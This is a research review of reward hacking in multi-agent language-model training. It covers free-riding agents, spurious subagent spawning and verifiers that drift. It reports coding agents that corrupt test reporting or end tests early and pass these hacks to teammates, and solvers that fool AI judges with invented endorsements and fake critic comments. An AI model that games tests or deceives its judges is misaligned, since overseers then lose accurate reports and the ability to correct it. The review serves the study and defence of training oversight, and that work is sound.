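
### Free-riding

An agent free-rides when it collects reward for results its teammates produce. A shared outcome reward makes this easy, since an agent that contributes nothing gets the same reward as the one that solved the problem.

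*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe case in a team of two. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors the work, and a reasoning agent carries it out. Both use the same weights with different instructions, and the only reward is for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often summarised or copied what the meta-thinking agent had written, or returned a blank response.

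The researchers measured this by blocking the model from attending to one agent's message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. A small change meant that the message had little influence. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

Accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems went from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it, a difference of three problems that could easily be chance. Across seven tests, a more informative comparison, the trained team averaged 52.0%, below the 55.1% of a single agent trained with GRPO from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

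Zhang and colleagues attribute the laziness to the training formula, which divides the updates from each attempt by its number of turns. If a two-turn attempt and a four-turn attempt both succeed, each turn of the shorter one gets twice the weight. Training therefore favours finishing in fewer turns, and attempts with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training. This explanation is incomplete because the formula also gives each turn of a short failed attempt a larger penalty, although Zhang and colleagues write that short failures are penalised less than long ones. The bias towards short attempts should therefore depend on how often the team succeeds.

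Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The full remedy adds a bonus for steps that influence what follows, averaged over similar steps in other attempts. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. With both changes, the team averaged 58.4%. But influence is also a proxy, because a confident mistake can influence a teammate as much as a correct step.

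An individual coach score should discourage blank messages, since a coach can see that they are blank. It does less to discourage an agent from convincingly restating its teammates' work. If the Code Executor's answer is correct, a Verifier that copies it and one that checks it both give the right answer, and the coach may score them alike. Checking makes a difference only when the answer is wrong, and wrong answers become rarer as the team improves.

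### Padded messages

Padding in one agent's message uses up the next agent's limited input and can hide the one detail that agent needs, but the writer's score may not reflect this harm. MAPPA's data-science configuration allows 16,384 tokens for each output but only 24,576 for each prompt, so two full-length messages from earlier agents would not fit into the Analyst's prompt.

The mathematics coach is prompted to judge how helpful an output is to the team, so in principle it should mark down padding. But when it scores the Problem Solver, its prompt includes only that agent's input and output, so it cannot see whether the draft helped or confused the Code Executor. For the same reason, it can miss redundant tool calls if their output looks diligent.

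A direct test would be to shorten or remove a message and run the later agents again, which amounts to a difference reward for a single message. Hardly anyone trains agents this way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 selected works and systems and finds only one that explicitly estimates the counterfactual effect of individual messages.

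### Subagents without a purpose

Some teams have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and creates subagents to work on the parts. If its reward includes a bonus for delegating, it can collect the bonus by creating subagents that do nothing useful.

The developers of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to deal with this. According to Kimi's announcement, the model can direct up to 100 subagents. In their technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team describe training the orchestrator with a reward in three parts:

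$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards creating subagents. It is meant to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself and never learns whether delegating would help. On its own, this term can encourage a form of reward hacking that the report calls "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task in a meaningful way. The middle term therefore rewards the share of subtasks that subagents complete. The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures whether the task succeeded and how good the result was.

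An orchestrator could satisfy both auxiliary terms by handing out trivial subtasks that always finish. Suppose it succeeds on 70% of tasks when it works alone and 60% when it also manages many pointless subagents, and suppose using the subagents earns it the full value of both bonuses. With $\lambda_1 = 0.2$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, its average reward is 0.9 with the subagents and 0.7 alone. Using the subagents gives a higher reward whenever the two weights add up to more than 0.1.

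This is why the Kimi Team gradually reduce both weights to zero during training. Early on, the bonuses encourage the orchestrator to try delegating. By the end, the reward depends only on the task's result, so the orchestrator no longer earns extra reward for a habit that lowers performance.

Annealing removes the reward for pointless subagents but does not penalise them. The team also limit the orchestrator's "critical steps", which count only the slowest subagent in each stage:

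$$C = \sum_t \bigl( m_t + \max_i s_{t,i} \bigr)$$

Here $C$ is the total number of critical steps, $m_t$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $s_{t,i}$ is the number subagent $i$ takes in that stage. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take ten each, the stage counts as 11 critical steps, although the agents take 31 steps in total. This encourages useful division of work. But adding a fourth subagent that takes two pointless steps leaves the count at 11, so the limit does not discourage wasted steps that run in parallel with a longer subagent.

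The Kimi Team kept the subagents' weights frozen throughout training because whether the final answer is right doesn't show which subagents did well. Frozen subagents also cannot learn to exploit the orchestrator's reward. Accuracy and parallelism rose together during training. On broad search tasks, the system scored 79.0% on a measure that combines precision and completeness, compared with 72.8% for a single agent. Those results support delegation in general, but they don't show how much each part of the reward contributed.

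### Verifiers that drift with the agents they check

A team's verifier can get worse at finding mistakes while its own score improves. Suppose a verifier catches 60% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. When half of the answers it sees are correct, its verdicts are right 75% of the time, compared with 50% if it accepted everything. When the other agents improve and 90% of answers are correct, its verdicts are right 87% of the time, but accepting everything would raise that to 90%, so rewarding it for accurate verdicts would teach it to accept every answer without checking.

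Once the verifier accepts almost everything, it catches few mistakes before they reach the final result. If the other agents' rewards depend on its approval, they also have less reason to avoid mistakes. The verifier and the other agents can then keep scoring well while the work gets worse.

MAPPA has some protection because the coach has the correct answer when it scores the Verifier's final action, and because the coach's weights never change. This protection would weaken if the coach became a trainable member of the team, which Li and colleagues suggest for future work. They leave open whether agents and coaches that evolve together without outside supervision can avoid "degenerate equilibria". Adding a critic to help the judge might not solve the problem, since the critic can learn to exploit the judge too. Developers could detect drift by testing every checkpoint's Verifier on the same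 correct answers and planted mistakes, so that changes in the other agents cannot affect the result.

### How reward hacking spreads between agents

Agents with separate weights can still pick up their teammates' habits, because they read one another's work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, at Meta and Duke University, tested whether a coding agent that had learned to cheat in training could pass the strategy on to agents that had not.

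They first trained models on about 47,000 synthetic documents about coding and testing environments. The documents described several ways to fool a test system and called them misaligned. The models then went through ordinary instruction training, followed by reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems, which rewarded them for passing tests in an ordinary, exploitable test system. They learned to use the tricks anyway. Two of these models became the sources for the later experiments: a Qwen model that mostly interfered with how test results were reported, and a Gemma model that mostly ended tests early.

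The targets were fourteen models without this training. In the basic experiment, each target attempted 163 held-out problems after seeing several passing programs that a source had written for other problems. The target was told that these were a teammate's earlier work. In a second version, a target whose first program failed saw the test output and could try again for up to eight rounds. In a third, the source wrote plans for the target to carry out and revised them after each failure.

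The table shows how often targets produced confirmed hacks. The first three columns of figures are for ten example programs.

| Target model | Copying the Qwen source | Copying the Gemma source | Retrying after failure (Qwen source) | Following the Qwen source's plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 37.2% |
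| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 1.4% | 59.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% | 8.7% | 24.3% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 17.9% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 44.4% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% | 36.7% | 15.7% |
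| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 80.6% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 24.9% | not tested |

Some of the most capable models copied the hacks most readily, even though the hacks came from much smaller models. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model must be both able and willing to use a hack. GPT-5.5 was certainly able, but it almost never copied a hack at the first attempt. After its own programs had failed, it used a hack in a quarter of cases. Llama-3.3-70B hardly ever copied from examples but hacked 40.9% of problems when a planner's instructions led it to. A test of one form of collaboration can therefore miss a weakness that appears in another.

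The figures in the columns are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. The retry column covers only problems on which the first program failed. If a target hacks in its first program, it passes the test and the problem is left out of this column, which may help explain why Claude Opus 4.7 drops from 84.9% to 17.9%. The plan column counts a problem if any of up to 16 attempts contained a hack.

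Control experiments link the spread of hacks to the sources' training. Sources that had either read the documents or undergone reinforcement learning, but not both, caused hacks in at most 2.1% of submissions. With an ordinary planner, the rate never exceeded 1.0%.

### When a hack outlasts its source

Hu and colleagues also arranged agents in chains. The first target learned from the source, the second from the first target, and so on for six agents. Only programs that passed the test system moved down the chain. Across all the problems, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. On problems that a model normally solved at most half the time, hacks persisted in several chains. They became more common there with Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Gemma source.

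A simple formula describes the difference. Suppose a small fraction $x$ of the shared programs are hacks and each agent sees $k$ of them. The chance of seeing one hack is about $kx$. Let $\theta_1$ be the probability that an agent produces a hack after seeing one, and $u_0$ the probability that it passes the test when it has seen none. Hacks then make up about $kx\theta_1 / u_0$ of the programs that the next agent sees, so each step multiplies their share by

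$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Hacks spread if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1, at least while they are rare. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, $\mathcal{R}$ is 2 for a team that passes 25% of its tasks honestly and about 0.6 for one that passes 80%. Hacks spread more easily on hard tasks because there are fewer honest successes to copy.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, the estimated $\mathcal{R}$ was 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the hacked program included comments justifying the trick, and below 1 when it did not. The comments also became more common and more persuasive along the chain. Examples from the sixth agent led Qwen3-235B to hack 87.1% of the time, compared with 15.6% for examples from the original Gemma source.

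The selection in these chains came from sharing only programs that passed, without any weight updates, and it favoured hacks that other agents would imitate. When the researchers mixed in enough honest solutions, the hacks declined at close to the point the formula predicted.

These teams had no coach, and the experiments covered only Python programming and three known kinds of exploit, so the adoption rates may not apply to coached teams. Exploits could still spread this way wherever agents reuse work because it scored well. In joint training, an agent that copied an overrated habit from a teammate would also be rewarded for it, which could make the habit permanent.

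### Effects on who gets the work

A hacking agent can also gain influence without turning other agents into hackers. Hu and colleagues had an orchestrator assign each task to one of four coding agents based on their past programs, pass rates, size and cost. Several orchestrator models chose the hacking agent more often than they chose an honest version of that agent. Some did so even without information about size and cost. The inflated pass rate made the hacker look competent, and each extra assignment gave it another chance to show its teammates hacked code.

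In another experiment, a model combined the work of one hacking agent and three honest ones into a final program. When at least one honest program had passed the test, at most 0.9% of the final programs were confirmed hacks. When only the hacker's program had passed, the rate reached 42.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 34.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with whichever of the two sources of hacks it was more vulnerable to. Even then, seven of the fourteen models stayed below 3% with both sources, so combining several agents' work does not always preserve a hack.

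### What code review gains and costs

When Hu and colleagues asked coding agents to check whether their own programs solved the problem, every agent delivered fewer hacks, but most still delivered some. Separate verifiers were more effective. When the team tried again after receiving a verifier's objections, it delivered fewer hacks with every verifier, and none or almost none with several of them.

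Adding a note that all tests had passed made most of the verifiers accept more hacks, even though the hacks had corrupted those tests. A coach that receives test results as evidence could make the same mistake.

The main drawback of verifiers is that they also reject good work. Even verifiers that let almost no hacks through rejected solutions that the researchers confirmed by hand were genuine. Each of these rejections makes the team redo a finished task.

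False rejections can also help hacks spread, because they remove honest examples that would have diluted them. If a verifier accepts a share $a_H$ of hacks and a share $a_N$ of other passing programs, the growth factor becomes

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{gate}} = \mathcal{R}\,\frac{a_H}{a_N}$$

When $\mathcal{R}$ is 3.4, a verifier that accepts every honest program can let through up to 29% of hacks before they begin to spread. If it rejects 40% of honest programs, that limit falls to about 18%.

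## Experiments in which an AI judge's reward rose and accuracy fell

Researchers can measure how far a judge's reward can drift from the truth only on tasks whose right answers they know and keep out of training. The coached data-science run had known results, but only 24 test attempts per checkpoint. Experiments with single models have been much larger, and in several of them the reward clearly rose while accuracy fell.

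### The overoptimisation curve

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then trained a language model against the smaller reward models and used the gold model only to track the quality of its answers.

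The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the score used in training kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the change in gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_{\text{init}}$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the early gains, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty weight in MAPPA's update) sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into them. The peak is where the slope is zero:

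$$\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \beta\, d^{*}$$

The gold score falls back to its starting value at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e$ times the distance at the peak and about 7.4 times the divergence there. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2.7$ with a gain of 1.36 and returns to its starting value at $d = 7.4$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 moves the peak to $d = 4.5$ and raises the gain to 1.79, so a slightly more robust judge allows much more useful training. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed.

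Gao and colleagues also tested the usual defence, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty, training settled closer to the starting model, but the gold score at any given distance from it was no better. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. If the result carries over, MAPPA's mild penalty delays reward hacking without making the coach harder to exploit.

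Later work supports the rise and fall more firmly than it supports the exact formula. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, but that a plain quadratic in $d$ fits about as well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best attainable gain depends on the data behind the reward model. If $M$ is the number of comparisons it learned from and $K$ is the divergence allowed, the gain grows roughly as

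$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Divergence beyond about $\log M$ therefore brings no further benefit, and ten times as many comparisons raise this limit by only about 2.3 units. The formula fitted well for 600 to 300,000 comparisons, but the tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training one. The formula also can't give a stopping point for a coach like MAPPA's, which follows a prompt and has not learned its scoring from a known number of comparisons.

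### Judges that accepted empty answers

In mathematics, known answers can replace the gold model. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a two-stage check. A fixed rule compared the model's answer with the correct one, and a small language model rechecked the answers the rule rejected. The recheck was meant to accept correct answers written in an unusual form.

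With an off-the-shelf model as the second judge, average accuracy on six tests reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rule alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the judge for the task. On a fixed set of answers, it now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and fewer of the incorrect ones. In training, however, the reward surged after about 450 updates, while the reward that GPT-4o would have given for the same answers fell steeply. The policy had learned to reply with a single symbol or a long string of gibberish, which the judge marked as correct. Even the best checkpoint averaged only 55.6%, lower than with the off-the-shelf judge.

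A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be in training. Another judge, which gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's reward throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a manipulative answer more opportunity to influence the verdict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a contrary result for open-ended tasks. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned rising rewards but falling marks from a stronger gold judge, while policies trained with reasoning judges earned very high marks from it. The gold judge is itself a language model, so its high marks are weaker evidence than correct answers would be.

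Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first. A flaw matters only if the policy sometimes produces the text that triggers it and the judge then accepts that text. They multiply the rates of these two events to get the flaw's exposure. With 256 answers per update, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three undeserved rewards per update. A pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers earns about 0.7.

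In all 12 of their main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern that fooled the judge most often took hold first in only 6 of them. The researchers had to plant the patterns in the starting model to get exploitation within 300 updates, because the natural rate was only 19 in 174,760 answers. They can therefore predict which pattern will take hold first much better than whether exploitation will occur in an ordinary run.

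Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. In GRPO, a trick that the judge accepts gets a large advantage if the other attempts at the same problem fail, and a small one if they succeed. MAPPA normalises across the whole batch, which would remove this difference. But an agent would still have more to gain from a trick on hard tasks, where honest work scores poorly.

### Planted biases and irrelevant facts

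Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to show that any one of them caused a decline. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a bias. They added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They tracked the ordinary score separately and used it to measure quality.

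In six of eight settings, the total reward rose while the ordinary score stalled or fell. Hacking began as early as update 68 and as late as update 478. It never began in the other two settings, perhaps because the feature was too rare in that kind of text for the policy to discover it. Hacking began sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers early in training. On a medical benchmark, the model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

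Rewards for factual accuracy can also be exploited. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a reward rose whenever the model added well-supported but irrelevant claims. The trained model's accuracy dropped sharply on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, though it rose from 3.4% to 5.2% on another test. Exploitation can also occur without changes to a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent loop in which a meaningless change of wording raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%.

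### Google DeepMind's debate study

The most detailed record of a judge becoming less reliable during training is a debate study that Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those on the AIME. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. It could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was grading a stronger one. The researchers chose this arrangement because developers may well use each generation of models to train the next.

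They compared three ways of setting the reward:

- In the single-player baseline, the policy writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct without seeing the true one. The judge votes eight times, and the reward is the share of votes in favour.
- In debate, a critic reads the solution and writes an objection before the judge votes. If the solver's reward is $r$, the critic's is $1 - r$. The same model plays both roles with different prompts, and training improves it at both.
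- In the third version, a program compares the final answer with the true one. This shows roughly how well the policy could do with a perfect judge.

The judge sees none of the private reasoning of either player.

In the baseline, the reward rose throughout training, but accuracy on held-out problems peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less often. The solver had learned to impersonate the judge or an imaginary critic in comments within its solutions. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its outputs by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

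One problem in the paper concerns a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and the eighth has been typed by lunch. The problem asks how many orders are possible for typing the letters that remain. The solver assumed that the ninth letter arrives immediately after the eighth is typed, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the ninth may already have been typed, or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. Each set of $k$ letters remaining from the first seven therefore allows $k + 2$ orders, for a total of 704. The solver followed its argument with a series of invented endorsements, including "Bob can't find flaws", though Bob is the critic and this version had no critic. The judge repeated the solver's argument and accepted it.

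### Measuring the judge's agreement with the truth

Kenton and colleagues track the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which they also use to define reward hacking. The invented figures below, for 100 solutions each, show how the coefficient changes under two opposite kinds of exploitation.

| | Right answers accepted / rejected | Wrong answers accepted / rejected | Solver's reward | Accuracy | Matthews correlation |
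|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge works well | 68 / 4 | 8 / 20 | 76% | 72% | 0.69 |
| Solver exploits judge | 64 / 1 | 28 / 7 | 92% | 65% | 0.32 |
| Critic exploits judge | 20 / 52 | 2 / 26 | 22% | 72% | 0.22 |

For the first row, the calculation is

$$\frac{68 \times 20 - 8 \times 4}{\sqrt{76 \times 72 \times 28 \times 24}} \approx 0.69$$

Like the baseline, the second row shows a higher reward, lower accuracy and weaker agreement. In the third row, the solver's reward has collapsed although its solutions are as good as before. The coefficient falls in both cases, which is useful in a debate because either player may learn to fool the judge.

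### Why a critic helped

Debate kept the judge's agreement with the truth steady for much longer. Accuracy rose more slowly than in the baseline, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver, but it then levelled off instead of falling.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The absence of a later decline matters more than the two-point gain at the peak, which is less certain than it looks because the analysis treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent and there was only one run with true answers.

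This is probably because the critic earns its reward by exposing errors that the judge would otherwise miss. In one debate, the solver had to minimise an expression and found a value that looked like the minimum. The critic pointed out that no three positive numbers could produce that value, and the judge ruled against the solver. A weak judge may be able to follow an explanation of such a flaw even if it could not find the flaw itself. The critic therefore makes bluffing riskier and solving the problem a better way to earn reward. Kenton and colleagues say that they do not fully understand the mechanism, and that the higher peak probably follows from the judge staying reliable for longer.

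The critic's standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on defeating them, and by late training it rarely conceded. The researchers accept this because they would deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. In their blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side whatever the facts.

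When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words, the baseline failed faster and debate became less stable. Letting the solver reply to the critic then restored accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. In these exchanges, critics invented quotations from the solutions, and solvers answered in capital letters with accusations of their own.

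### Why the critic needed a word limit

Debate made matters worse in preliminary runs that had no limit on the critic's visible text. The critic's objections grew much longer, it won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The judge favored longer text, and the critic also had the advantage of writing second, so it could tailor its objections to the solution. When correct solutions lose as often as wrong ones, the solver can't learn from its reward which solutions are correct.

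Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones, but did not limit the private reasoning. All three limits worked, though at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. However, some real errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a critic under these limits cannot help the judge see them.

Other remedies failed. When the judge was shown two solutions and asked for the better one, the solver exploited it faster than in the baseline, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. Asking the solver to write short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy decline more steeply. Coaching also relies on small pieces of work being easier to judge, so this result is a warning for it, but only a mild one because the judge gave a single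 verdict on the final answer rather than scoring the steps.

Neither allowing draws nor using a critic that did not learn did better than the baseline. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) provides contrary evidence on the second point. It found that a fixed critic helped and that improving the critic added no measurable benefit. However, the study selected the best of many outputs instead of updating weights, so its solvers could use only tricks they already produced occasionally. A solver in training can move beyond those tricks, and may then need a critic that improves too. Kenton and colleagues' test of fixed critics was only preliminary, so the question remains open.

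### Critics that learned to fool the judge

*RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment from about the same time, in which the problem appeared mainly on the critic's side. The debaters were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the weaker of the two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer version of the debate, the judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 updates, mostly because it rejected correct solutions.

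The critics had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. Some first agreed that a solution was correct, then attacked it in their last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The same happened with a stronger judge, but more slowly.

Solver accuracy nevertheless kept rising as the solver's score fell. A plausible explanation is that training compared the reward for each attempt only with the rewards for the solver's other attempts at the same problem. If the judge rejects most solutions but rejects wrong ones slightly more often, correct solutions still score above average. This pattern is the reverse of the coach's warning sign, a score that rises while success stalls.

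The evidence is more limited than DeepMind's, because the published curves come from one random seed and each turn could use at most 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the starting model could already solve most of the problems, which leaves less room for accuracy to improve or for the critic's objections to matter.

### Knowing when to stop

Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to find the baseline's peak accuracy of 72.6%, but developers who had those answers would normally train on them. A developer with only the judge's reward would see the reward keep rising after accuracy peaked. If they chose the checkpoint with the highest reward, they would get one whose accuracy had already fallen.

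Testing on new problems doesn't reveal reward hacking if the same judge marks the answers. In the debate study, the baseline's reward rose on held-out problems too, since a trick that fools the judge on one problem tends to work on others. With only a fifth of the training data, reward on the training problems rose faster and held-out accuracy was worse. The same could happen to a coached team with only 64 training tasks.

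The overoptimisation curve does not solve this problem, because estimating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires the gold scores. Without true answers, one could still see the judge's replies getting shorter, but the handicapped judge's replies also got shorter under debate, so shorter replies do not distinguish the runs that fail from the rest. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of true answers on open-ended tasks. This works only to the extent that the two judges have different weaknesses.

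Checking the judge against human labels can also mislead if the sample is small. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge tuned on 15 code directories exactly matched human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

### From one policy to a coached team

The experiment closest to a coached team is Park's *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a student project at Stanford University. Park trained teams of three coding agents, each a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and its own trainable add-on weights. A frozen 3-billion-parameter model set the reward based on the agents' conversation and program, without access to the tests that the program had to pass. Only the rule for dividing the reward differed between teams. Each result is an average over five runs on 50 held-out problems.

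| Reward | Judge's score | Share of programs passing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Team, one shared score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Team, a separate grade for each agent | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Separate grades most closely resemble MAPPA's coaching, and they coincided with a high judge score and a low pass rate. The judge gave at least 0.5 to a failing program on 40.5% of problems, but gave less than 0.5 to a passing one on only 1.3%. In its stated reasons, the judge praised teamwork and discussion in cases where the program failed every test.

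Counterfactual credit, a difference reward that uses a resampled contribution as the default, did much better. This is surprising because the difference is still measured in the judge's score, so an agent that only makes the work look better should also get credit. As Park describes it, the rule would also reinforce some harmful contributions. It multiplies the individual reward by the team's advantage, and when an agent harms an attempt that was already below average, both numbers are negative and their product is positive. The held-out results don't include a figure for the untrained team, so some of the gap may have existed before training. The project is good evidence that a team can earn high grades for failing work, but weaker evidence about which reward rule prevents it.

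MAPPA differs from the other experiments in ways that could make reward hacking either less or more likely. Its coach is much stronger than the agents it scores, whereas DeepMind's judge was weaker than its policy. The coach also sees tool output and, when scoring the last agent, the correct answer. These are advantages, although Kenton and colleagues suspect that a policy trained hard enough would find flaws in any fixed judge. The coach scores the earlier agents' text without the answer, much as DeepMind's judge scored its solver. A false endorsement in a Problem Solver's draft could mislead both the coach and the Verifier that reads it.

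MAPPA's runs were also short, with about a hundred updates in mathematics and 84 in data science. Huang and colleagues' policy took about 450 updates to learn to exploit its judge. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, an exploit became established after it had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. MAPPA's data-science team made about 2,700 training attempts, so a trick would have to succeed in roughly one attempt in eleven to be rewarded even 234 times. The comparison is rough because the training settings differ, but it suggests that runs as short as MAPPA's could reinforce a common habit, such as heavy formatting, and would probably not reinforce a rare trick. A longer run with the same coach could reinforce both.

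## Response length and tool-call rate as sanity checks

Li and colleagues recommend recording behavioural metrics, such as response length and tool-call rate, throughout training as "sanity checks" for detecting reward hacking. These metrics require neither correct answers nor a judge, so developers can track them for every training attempt instead of a few dozen test attempts. A sudden shift shows that the agents' behaviour has changed, and developers can then investigate why. Li and colleagues don't say how large a shift should cause concern, or in which direction. Their own mathematics runs and a later study of a video-editing agent show that such a rule would be hard to set.

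### What the metrics count

Developers can calculate both metrics per action or per attempt, and the choice can change the conclusion. In MAPPA's mathematics team, the tool-call rate is the share of the Code Executor's actions that contain a tool call, and response length is the average number of tokens in an agent's reply. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, count an agent's tool calls per attempt and measure length as characters of reasoning per turn. The two kinds of count are related by

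$$\text{calls per attempt} = \text{turns per attempt} \times \text{calls per turn}$$

The tool-call rate, measured as a share of actions, can stay the same even when the number of calls increases greatly. A Code Executor that runs one program and stops has a rate of 100%, and so does one that runs a program in each of five turns. Repetition alone can also raise the rate. If the agent writes its answer in a separate last turn, its rate is 50% with one program and 80% with four.

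The definition should also state whether failed calls count. Li and colleagues' main text refers to a "successful tool call rate", but their chart's caption describes the share of actions that contain any tool call. Submitting more broken code would raise the rate only under the caption's definition.

A third metric is the truncation rate, the share of attempts that hit a limit on tokens, turns or time before delivering a result. Zhao and colleagues count every attempt that hits a limit, even if the agent had already saved a usable file.

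### MAPPA's mathematics runs

As the 4-billion-parameter agents became more accurate, the Code Executor called tools in a much larger share of its actions, and all three agents wrote shorter replies. The 1.5-billion-parameter agents behaved much as they had before training, yet their accuracy on the AMC rose more than twice as much as the larger agents' did. In the harder version of the task, where each agent could read only the previous agent's output, the larger agents started with more tool calls and shorter replies, and both changes continued with training.

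An alarm triggered by any large shift would therefore have flagged the larger model's main run, which includes the paper's best-supported improvement. It would not have flagged the smaller model, whose accuracy also improved. Li and colleagues interpret the shift as the larger model learning to use its tools better. That is plausible, but the metrics can't confirm it, because the reward directly favoured both changes.

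Li and colleagues tell the coach to consider whether each agent "stayed within output length limit", and they also tell the agents about the limit. A Verifier whose reply exceeds the cut-off of about 4,000 tokens can lose its final answer, so shorter replies could raise both the coach's score and the team's success even if reasoning does not improve.

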